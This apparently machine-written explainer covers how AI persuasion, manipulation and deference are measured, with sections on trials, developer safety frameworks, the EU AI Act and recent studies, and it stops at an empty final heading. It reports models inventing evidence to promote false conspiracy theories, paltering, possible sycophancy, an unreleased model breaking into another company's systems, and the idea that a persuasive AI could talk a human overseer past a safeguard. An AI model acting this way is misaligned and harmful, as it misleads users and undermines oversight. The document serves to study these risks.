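# How AI persuasion, manipulation and user deference are measured

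## What these evaluations measure

Evaluations of AI influence test how a conversation with an AI system affects a person's beliefs and choices. AI companies, universities and government institutes run them, mostly on chatbots built from language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The evaluations cover persuasion, which is any communication that aims to change what a person believes or does; manipulation, which is persuasion that bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning; and deference, which is adopting an AI's answer or preference because the AI gave it.

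Suppose a person plans to put £5,000 of savings into an index fund and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot recommends shares in a single company, and ten minutes later the person buys them. Evaluations of persuasion test whether the chatbot caused the change, or whether the person might have made it anyway after an evening's reading. Evaluations of manipulation examine whether the chatbot gave accurate figures about the company, or invented a deadline and warned about being left behind. Evaluations of deference examine whether the person weighed the advice or simply adopted it.

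Researchers measure efficacy, propensity and deference separately because the results can differ within the same conversation. A chatbot may use manipulative tactics without changing the user's beliefs or behaviour. It may also give honest but mistaken financial advice that the user follows without question, putting their savings at risk without any manipulation. Efficacy is how much an AI changes beliefs or behaviour, compared with a group not exposed to its influence. Propensity is how often the AI uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. To measure deference, researchers compare the user's final decision with what the AI favoured, using metrics that depend on whether the question has a right answer.

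The investment case closely resembles a real experiment. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants made decisions in simulated investment scenarios. The researchers recorded each person's attitude, then randomly assigned them to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, or a model that steered them without such instructions. Afterwards, they recorded the person's attitude again and offered them a choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the paper behind the announcement, reports that this choice had real stakes. The team also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts, so the design covers both efficacy and propensity. Attitude scores can't show whether participants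 deferred to the model, because someone who checked its reasoning and someone who took it on trust can show the same change.

### The parts of an experiment

Anna Gausen of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI, writes in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that an AI influences a human when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the AI, so experimenters compare groups of people instead.

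Suppose 2,000 people take part in an experiment about the company's shares. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A computer randomly picks 1,000 of them to talk to the chatbot and puts the other 1,000 in a control group. This *random assignment* gives both groups a similar mix of cautious and reckless investors. The *control condition* can be no AI, a neutral AI or static information, and here it is a one-page factsheet. The choice of control changes what the result means. If the control group reads a factsheet, the measured effect is what the conversation adds to the information. If the control group gets nothing, the measured effect also includes the effect of the information itself.

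On a *before-and-after belief scale*, everyone rates the shares from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot or reading the factsheet. If the average rises from 40 to 55 in the chatbot group and from 40 to 45 in the factsheet group, the chatbot's effect is 15 − 5 = 10 points. Without the factsheet group as a control, an experimenter would have attributed all 15 points to the chatbot.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into *standard deviations*, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation in this experiment is 25 points, an effect of 10 points is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations, which a reader can compare with a result from a seven-point scale converted the same way.

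Studies usually record behaviour as a yes or a no, and the simplest unit for an effect on it is the *percentage point*. If 60% of the chatbot group buy the shares and 50% of the control group do, the effect is 10 percentage points. The same result could appear in a press release as a 20% increase, since 60 is a fifth more than 50.

Some papers report an *odds ratio* instead. The odds of buying are the number of buyers divided by the number of non-buyers. They are 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5 with the chatbot and 500 ÷ 500 = 1 without it, so the odds ratio is 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. An odds ratio of 1.5 is easy to misread as "1.5 times as likely", but people in the chatbot group were 1.2 times as likely to buy. If only 5% of the control group had bought, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to about 7.3%, a little over 2 percentage points instead of 10.

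A *confidence interval* shows how much a result might be due to chance in who took part and which group they were assigned to. For the 10-point difference in buying, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 percentage points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the interval would run from about −4 to 24. Because that interval includes zero, the experimenters could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect. This is the main reason good experiments on persuasion are large and expensive.

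### From refusal tests to trials with people

Most evaluations of AI influence involve no human participants at all. Gausen sorts the methods into five, in rising order of complexity and cost.

Refusal benchmarks are among the most automated of these evaluations, and a computer can run a whole benchmark on every new model. Researchers send the model a fixed set of requests to influence someone, under different conditions, and count how often it complies. The count measures only willingness, since a model may agree to write a manipulative message but write one that convinces nobody. These benchmarks also miss any influence that a model exerts without being asked. AISI's own automated work includes RealityTest, a benchmark released in June 2026 that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

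The next type of evaluation is an automated conversation over several turns between the model and a simulated user. Researchers can watch influence tactics emerge during the exchange, but they need more computing and have to design believable users. They cannot observe a change of mind, because the simulated user has no savings to lose and held no convictions before the conversation began.

In red teaming, experts act as users and try to provoke bad behaviour. Their time is scarce and expensive. The method is good for finding out what a model can be made to do, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter that behaviour, because the experts are looking for it.

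Monitoring usage data means analysing the chat logs of a model already in public use. The users and their problems are real, but the method requires access to private conversations, which mostly only the developer has. It also starts after release, when harm may already have happened. There is usually no control condition, so if a user says in a chat that they have decided to buy shares, researchers cannot tell what the user would have done without the chatbot. They also cannot tell from the log whether the user bought the shares.

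The most expensive method is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which uses real people, random assignment and a control condition, as in the example above. Gausen calls RCTs the gold standard for measuring the outcome of influence. She argues that influence, unlike skill at programming, depends on more than the model's text, including who the user is, what they already thought, how long the interaction lasts and the setting. An automated test can detect a persuasive argument in a reply, but the argument's effect depends on the reader.

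In one AISI trial, researchers followed 3,500 people through a month of conversations with AI systems. They varied how strongly the systems sought a social relationship with the user by using steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that turn a trait up or down. Gausen reports that over the month people sought more AI companionship but enjoyed it less, and that they became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking models. Even a careful reading of the transcripts would not have separated wanting companionship from enjoying it, and a single-session trial would have detected only the immediate lift in mood.

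RCTs can need to be very large. AISI ran three experiments on political persuasion with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 issues. Few organisations can pay for that, and none can repeat it for every new model. Experimenters also cannot ethically try to talk participants into serious harm, so they use milder stakes. King warns that behaviour in Google DeepMind's controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and adds that the company is still working out how to ethically test more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs. The cheap methods complement RCTs because they can cover every model and some requests too dangerous to try on people, while RCTs show whether the things those methods count have any effect on people.

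### Who asks for the measurements

Governments are among those that want these evaluations. AISI lists "human influence" among its research areas, alongside subjects such as cyber misuse and autonomous systems. Gausen gives two reasons for making it a priority. First, reports already link conversations with AI to suicides, fraud and conspiracy theories, but researchers understand little about cause and effect in such cases. Second, persuasion could weaken AI safety more broadly, because many safeguards depend on a person approving or refusing something, and an AI that can persuade that person can get past the safeguard. Gausen's example is the theft of a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained system.

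The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess harmful manipulation and three other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and cyber offence. For each risk, they must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if not. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU regulation, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave 2 August 2026 as the date of full enforcement.

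Developers need the results to make decisions about release. How much a result counts depends on the company's safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one triggers.

### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI included persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded each category from "low" to "critical". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion by the spring of 2025.

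OpenAI then removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the version of 15 April 2025, under which OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the criterion that persuasion fails. The most likely one is "instantaneous or irremediable", because opinions shift gradually and people can change them back.

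Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its "research categories", the risks it lists as not yet ready for tracking. His objection has force, because a company that thought its measurements were immature could have put persuasion on that list and kept developing them.

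Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite step and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, keeps the level. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google still labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

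Google's threshold is hard to connect to experimental results. An RCT might show that a model moves investment decisions by 10 percentage points, but Google's definition gives no figure for "substantially". Inferring severe harm in society from a shift in a laboratory also requires an argument about who would misuse the model and on how many people. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, which covers weapons of mass destruction and the risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not yet manipulation. Google accepts, much as OpenAI's criteria imply, that harm from manipulation develops slowly and that society can defend itself. It draws a milder conclusion from this, keeping the category but arguing against costly security for the model's weights.

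Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's safety documents in May 2026, when the company published a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its four risk categories match those in the EU code. For three of them, OpenAI estimates severity and probability and describes tiers of capability. It has no such tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach exploratory, arguing that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand. The document's general definition of systemic risk also fits manipulation poorly. It includes harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas an influence campaign may affect millions of people slightly over several months.

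The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's own decisions, as OpenAI (2026) stated when it published the second document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The changes Axios described concern security and the monitoring of training, not persuasion. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still judged its new model by the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished rewrite by early December.

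Google and OpenAI disagree about which method to rely on. King describes trials with people as the foundation for how Google tests its models for manipulation, including Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI prefers to monitor for misuse once a model is in use. Monitoring can catch an organised influence campaign, which leaves traces across many accounts. It is much weaker at detecting manipulation of the investor with £5,000, whose conversation looks like ordinary advice and has no control group for comparison. Each company's framework also only marginally covers that investor, since both companies mainly have in mind people who misuse a model to manipulate others. Regulators may eventually want both kinds of evidence. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the European Commission's AI Office met the code's signatories in July 2026 and discussed how data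 from real-world use could complement evaluations before release.

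## Telling manipulation from legitimate persuasion

A chatbot that walks the investor through the company's accounts might sell as many shares as one that invents a deadline. An evaluator who wants to tell the two apart needs a definition of manipulation, and Google DeepMind's work builds on one from 2024. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call an AI's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

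1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine the user's autonomy in deciding, or the quality of their decision-making.

Rational persuasion also meets the first condition, but it works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The user must be able to follow the reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues class a correct argument made in jargon the user can't understand as disguised manipulation.

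Deception is manipulation that causes false beliefs, such as belief in the invented deadline. Someone can also manipulate the investor without deception, for example by exploiting guilt about not providing for the family. Coercion restricts a person's options, as when an employer threatens to sack anyone who sells the company's shares. Nudging leaves every option open but changes how they are arranged, for example by ticking a box in advance.

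*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats nudging as distinct from manipulation, but philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the two. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) accept nutrition labels as legitimate because they are in plain view and help people reflect. They find it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthier food at eye level, because this is meant to influence diners without their noticing.

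The 2024 definition does not mention intent, whereas the 2026 paper describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. Requiring intent is awkward for software. An algorithm could try out thousands of notifications, keep whichever ones sell most, and settle on a false countdown that nobody chose. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that accounts based on the manipulator's intentions are hard to apply to cases like this. The 2024 definition is easier to test with, because an evaluator can judge an output's likely effect on a reader without first deciding whether a language model intends anything.

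### Hidden influence and induced mistakes

The third condition is the hardest to define. Influence that skips reasoning altogether is too narrow a definition, since it covers little besides subliminal messages and hypnosis and misses guilt trips, but any influence other than facts and arguments is too broad, since it covers wearing a suit to a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, describes this problem and several attempts to solve it.

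Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the target decides, in a way the target could not easily notice. People can allow for an influence once they know about it, which is why they feel "played" when they discover it too late. An obvious counterexample is a teenager openly nagging for a new phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping or temptation is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation, but that is hard to believe of nagging. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the weaker claim that manipulation is often covert but does not have to be.

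Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Noggle later extended the account to pressure, arguing that it leads people into the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. Some philosophers doubt this, and Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture manipulation. Noggle's standards are still useful to evaluators because it is easier to check whether a particular fear is out of proportion than whether someone's autonomy has suffered.

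### Process harm, outcome harm and four hard cases

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can cause outcome harm. For example, rational persuasion causes outcome harm if a chatbot gives someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder as a result.

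**A true but frightening health warning.** A chatbot describes to a smoker, accurately and in detail, how people die of lung cancer. The smoker is frightened and quits. Fear contributed to the decision, but it was proportionate to a real danger, so by Noggle's standard this is legitimate persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues use "fearmongering" only for exaggerated or invented dangers. They include exaggeration by repetition, so a chatbot that brought up a one-in-a-million side effect in every reply could manipulate someone without saying anything false.

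A list of accurate facts can still mislead through what it omits, and El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can make persuasion harmful. Every answer leaves something out, but the choice of what to omit can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a crowded subway car, where bumping into people is unavoidable but shoving a rival out of the door is still wrong. A sensible test is whether the omissions would mislead someone who took the list for the whole picture. A barrister's closing speech passes because the jury knows whose side the barrister is on, but a chatbot fails if a user asks for the pros and cons of a mortgage and gets only the pros. Even the control group in Google DeepMind's trials read one-sided information cards, so the baseline was static selective information rather than a balanced account.

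A user keeps putting off a cancer screening, and a chatbot falsely says that the clinic has one appointment left. The user goes, and doctors catch a tumour early. This is manipulation, with process harm but a very good outcome. Many philosophers think the lie still counts against the chatbot's action, though the benefit may outweigh it. Susser and colleagues add that even kind manipulation leaves people unable to understand their own behaviour. The chatbot should have been honest if that would also have got the user to the clinic.

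A chatbot might recommend running shoes that fit the user's needs and say only true things about them, but hide that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. For Susser and colleagues, this resembles "native advertising", which catches people off guard because it looks like ordinary content. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also singles out hidden influence that can be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. El-Sayed and colleagues' conditions give a less certain answer, since the chatbot misrepresents nothing about the shoes but does present paid advice as disinterested. The 2026 paper requires transparent goals for rational persuasion. The recommendation is best classed as manipulation, because a user who knew about the payment would have had a reason to check the advice. An evaluator could not detect the payment from the transcript alone and would need to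 see the company's instructions to the model.

### The tactic used

Evaluators can't examine thousands of conversations this closely, so they need a simpler standard. The one closest to the definition is whether the model uses manipulative tactics. El-Sayed and colleagues list tactics such as gaslighting (making someone doubt their own sense of reality), threats, scapegoating and false claims of expertise. They rank deception and openly manipulative strategies as the most likely to cause process harm, and personalisation as the least likely. Evaluators can look for these tactics in a model's replies before release, without exposing anyone to them. People also disagree less about tactics than about outcomes. Almost nobody defends gaslighting, whereas advice to track calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

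The strongest objection is that the wording of a text often does not show which tactic it uses. A labeller has to know how dangerous a drug is before calling a frightening sentence about it fearmongering. Many real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body, and they concede that the distinction between the two is "hard to sustain in practice".

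A tactic may also fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* argues that attempts can harm people regardless of their impact, but this is debatable. If the investor dismisses the false deadline and checks the accounts, it is hard to see how the attempt damaged the investor's reasoning. Counting the attempt still makes sense as a warning about the model, since the same tactic may work on another user.

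### The harm caused

EU law relies much more on harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans an AI practice only if it meets several conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to others. Article 5(1)(b) separately covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as old age.

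The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat the technique, the distortion and the harm as separate components of the ban. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a chatbot that promotes self-harm to its users. The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

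Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) takes the guidelines to mean that the provider or deployer must intend significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. The Act's wording favours the broader reading, because it covers effects as well as objectives, and likely harm as well as intended harm. Enforcement might settle the matter. Regulators have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action under it by early 2026.

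The harm condition stops a severe ban from covering ordinary advertising and honest advice that turns out badly. But it is a fundamentally flawed test for manipulation, because harm and manipulation can occur without each other. The lie about the screening appointment and the sponsored running shoes would probably both fall outside Article 5, since neither leaves the user significantly worse off. Privacy World similarly notes that the guidelines could be read as permitting covert manipulation for the user's own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

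The condition is also nearly impossible to test directly, because researchers can ethically run experiments only with mild stakes. Google DeepMind's 2026 paper argues that a small loss per person can add up to serious harm across a society. That is plausible, but a small loss in a trial does not show that a model meets the legal threshold.

### Whether belief moves towards the truth

Another option is to check whether people end up with more accurate beliefs, regardless of how the AI persuades them. If truth were more persuasive than falsehood, people would have some natural protection against AI that misleads them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is, in four studies with 3,996 Americans.

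Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory, and recorded their belief again afterwards. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The first three studies used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fourth used four frontier models of the time, which kept their normal safeguards but were allowed to invent evidence. This table shows the average change in belief, and how many of the model's factual claims were false when it argued for the conspiracy.

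| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's effect on belief did not differ significantly in size between arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it, with or without its safeguards. Newer models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth either. Participants' own impressions did not protect them. In the first study, they rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

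The fourth model in the last study, GPT-5.2, instead mostly declined to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even among people whose chatbot had instructions to raise it. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false.

The accuracy instruction had a similar but weaker effect on GPT-4o. When told to use only truthful arguments, the model failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. The instruction did not significantly weaken its arguments against conspiracies. This is encouraging for developers, but an accuracy instruction would not stop someone who controls the model's instructions and wants to mislead people.

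Some results favored the truth. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth study, participants wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would publicly support it by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points with any model. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims also brought belief below its starting level. However, that correction came immediately, and a user misled outside a study would not normally get one.

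The accurate version of GPT-4o still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. Fact-checking a model claim by claim can miss paltering, because a list of accurate facts can lead to a false conclusion. Checking the participant's final belief avoids that problem.

The most serious objection to the truth standard is that people can arrive at a true belief by bad means. In the first study, 11.8% of the model's claims against conspiracies were also false, and a participant persuaded by one of them moved closer to the truth through deception. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, covers this case because it holds that getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason can be manipulation. The standard also works only for questions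 with a known answer, so researchers can apply it to whether a government staged an attack but not to whether taxes should rise.

### Whether opinion moves as deliberation would move it

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence with that of a fair discussion on questions without a right answer. It uses Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after giving them balanced briefing materials, small-group discussions and the chance to question competing experts. People who disagree about tax policy may still agree that this is a legitimate way to change someone's mind about it.

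Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including voting, energy, taxes and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the US and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed a set of proposals with the chatbot, and the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Participants rated their views from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

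The changes tended to run in the same direction. This association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the other political ones (p = 0.02), but it did not appear in the control group. Individual views moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones, counting moves in either direction, though some of this is noise from answering the same question twice. The researchers found no robust difference between the six models in how they affected views, even though participants liked some models much more than others.

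The Deliberative Polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged. Opinions overall had converged in the polls but became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, whereas a discussion group contains people who disagree. They did not test this explanation.

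The standard's main weakness is that a match with a Deliberative Poll does not rule out manipulation. A chatbot that raised support for a carbon tax by one point using invented statistics would score the same on DeliberationBench as one that raised it by one point through honest discussion. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the same shift can come from different mechanisms and advise against training models to match the polls. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because a model might give people relevant information that the poll's briefing materials left out. The researchers recommend investigating large differences individually, especially any that would benefit the model's developer.

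Deliberative Polls are expensive and go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Evaluators also cannot use this standard for most of the private decisions people bring to a chatbot, because no Deliberative Poll covers a question such as whether one person should put £5,000 into a single company.

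## Changes in belief and action as a measure of persuasion

Experimenters measure the size of an influence the same way whether or not it is legitimate. The *persuasive effect* of an AI is the average final belief of the people who talked to it, minus the average final belief of a control group. The definition leaves out starting beliefs because random assignment makes them roughly equal in the two groups.

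### Calculating the effect

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for new nuclear power stations. (The figures are invented.) They recruit only opponents, defined as people who rate their support below 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The group's average rating is 25 before talking to the chatbot and 41 afterwards, an apparent gain of 16 points.

The control group chatted about gardening instead of nuclear power, and its average also rose, from 25 to 33. Some people had given a lower rating than usual the first time, through carelessness or a bad mood, and gave their usual rating the second time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it tends to appear whenever researchers select people for an extreme score. The persuasive effect is therefore 41 − 33 = 8 points, half the raw change.

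A raw change can also hide an effect. If a power station accident is in the news during the study, the control group might fall from 60 to 52 while the chatbot group stays at 60. The chatbot group's before-and-after change is zero, but the persuasive effect is again 8 points.

Researchers still record starting beliefs, because random assignment never balances two groups perfectly. If the chatbot group started at 26 and the control group at 25, part of the final gap was there from the beginning. The usual correction is:

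effect = (difference in final averages) − *b* × (difference in starting averages)

Here *b* is the number of points by which final belief differs for each one-point difference in starting belief. With *b* = 0.8, the effect is 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 7.2 points. The correction also removes much of the variation between people, which narrows the confidence interval.

In many studies, the AI argues against each participant's existing view. Researchers then count movement towards the AI's side as positive, because otherwise supporters who became less supportive would cancel out opponents who became more supportive.

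### Strength, side and action

An average effect of 8 points can arise in different ways. Everyone might move from 20 to 28 and remain opposed, or everyone might move from 46 to 54 and change sides. Or one person in ten might move from 10 to 90 while the rest don't change. Researchers who care about votes therefore also report how many people change sides. That number depends heavily on how many people started near the middle and on how the researchers count neutral answers.

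Participants also lose nothing by giving a particular rating, so those who guess what the researchers are hoping for can simply give that rating. Some experiments therefore measure actions that require a small but genuine sacrifice, such as signing a real petition under one's own name or giving up 50p of a payment.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who are unusually good at changing minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured views on ten British policy proposals.

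The least skilled human persuaders were 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Another 87 were selected from 1,154 entrants through a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

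The researchers tried to help the experts perform as well as possible. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue, had three weeks' notice and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders in each expert group won up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus on each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI.

Each participant rated a proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics, so the measured effects include the effect of any information participants learned. The researchers instructed the persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade mainly by providing information.

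The AI models moved views by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the elite debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over ordinary workers. AI also made more people switch sides. Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

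Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and open any of their old conversations to see what it would have written at a given point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on views rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed worked much better, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

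Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it delivers more information. The constraint cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. These results are good evidence for the conclusion but not proof, because the constraint changed length and speed together, and people who make more claims may also argue better in other ways. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, and their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

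The unconstrained figure is the relevant one for judging how chatbots can affect readers, because real chatbots do write 300 words in an instant. The setting is a more serious limit, because canvassers can normally use their voice and face, but here they had only a text box, where they could not paste prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. The experiments show that AI is better at persuading strangers in text chat, but not that it is better in other settings.

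### Real donations

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of ratings. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

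Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The headline claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective is the ratio of these two effects. The difference of 14.7p is more reliable than the ratio, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave after talking to it also gave 12.9p more on average.

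Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the result is overstated because £1 is very little money and participants had only just received it. AppcoUK's fundraising history supports this objection. The firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and those donors gave money they already had. Evidence that AI is better than professionals at persuading people to give a few pence does not show that it would be better at persuading them to give £36.

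### Real petitions

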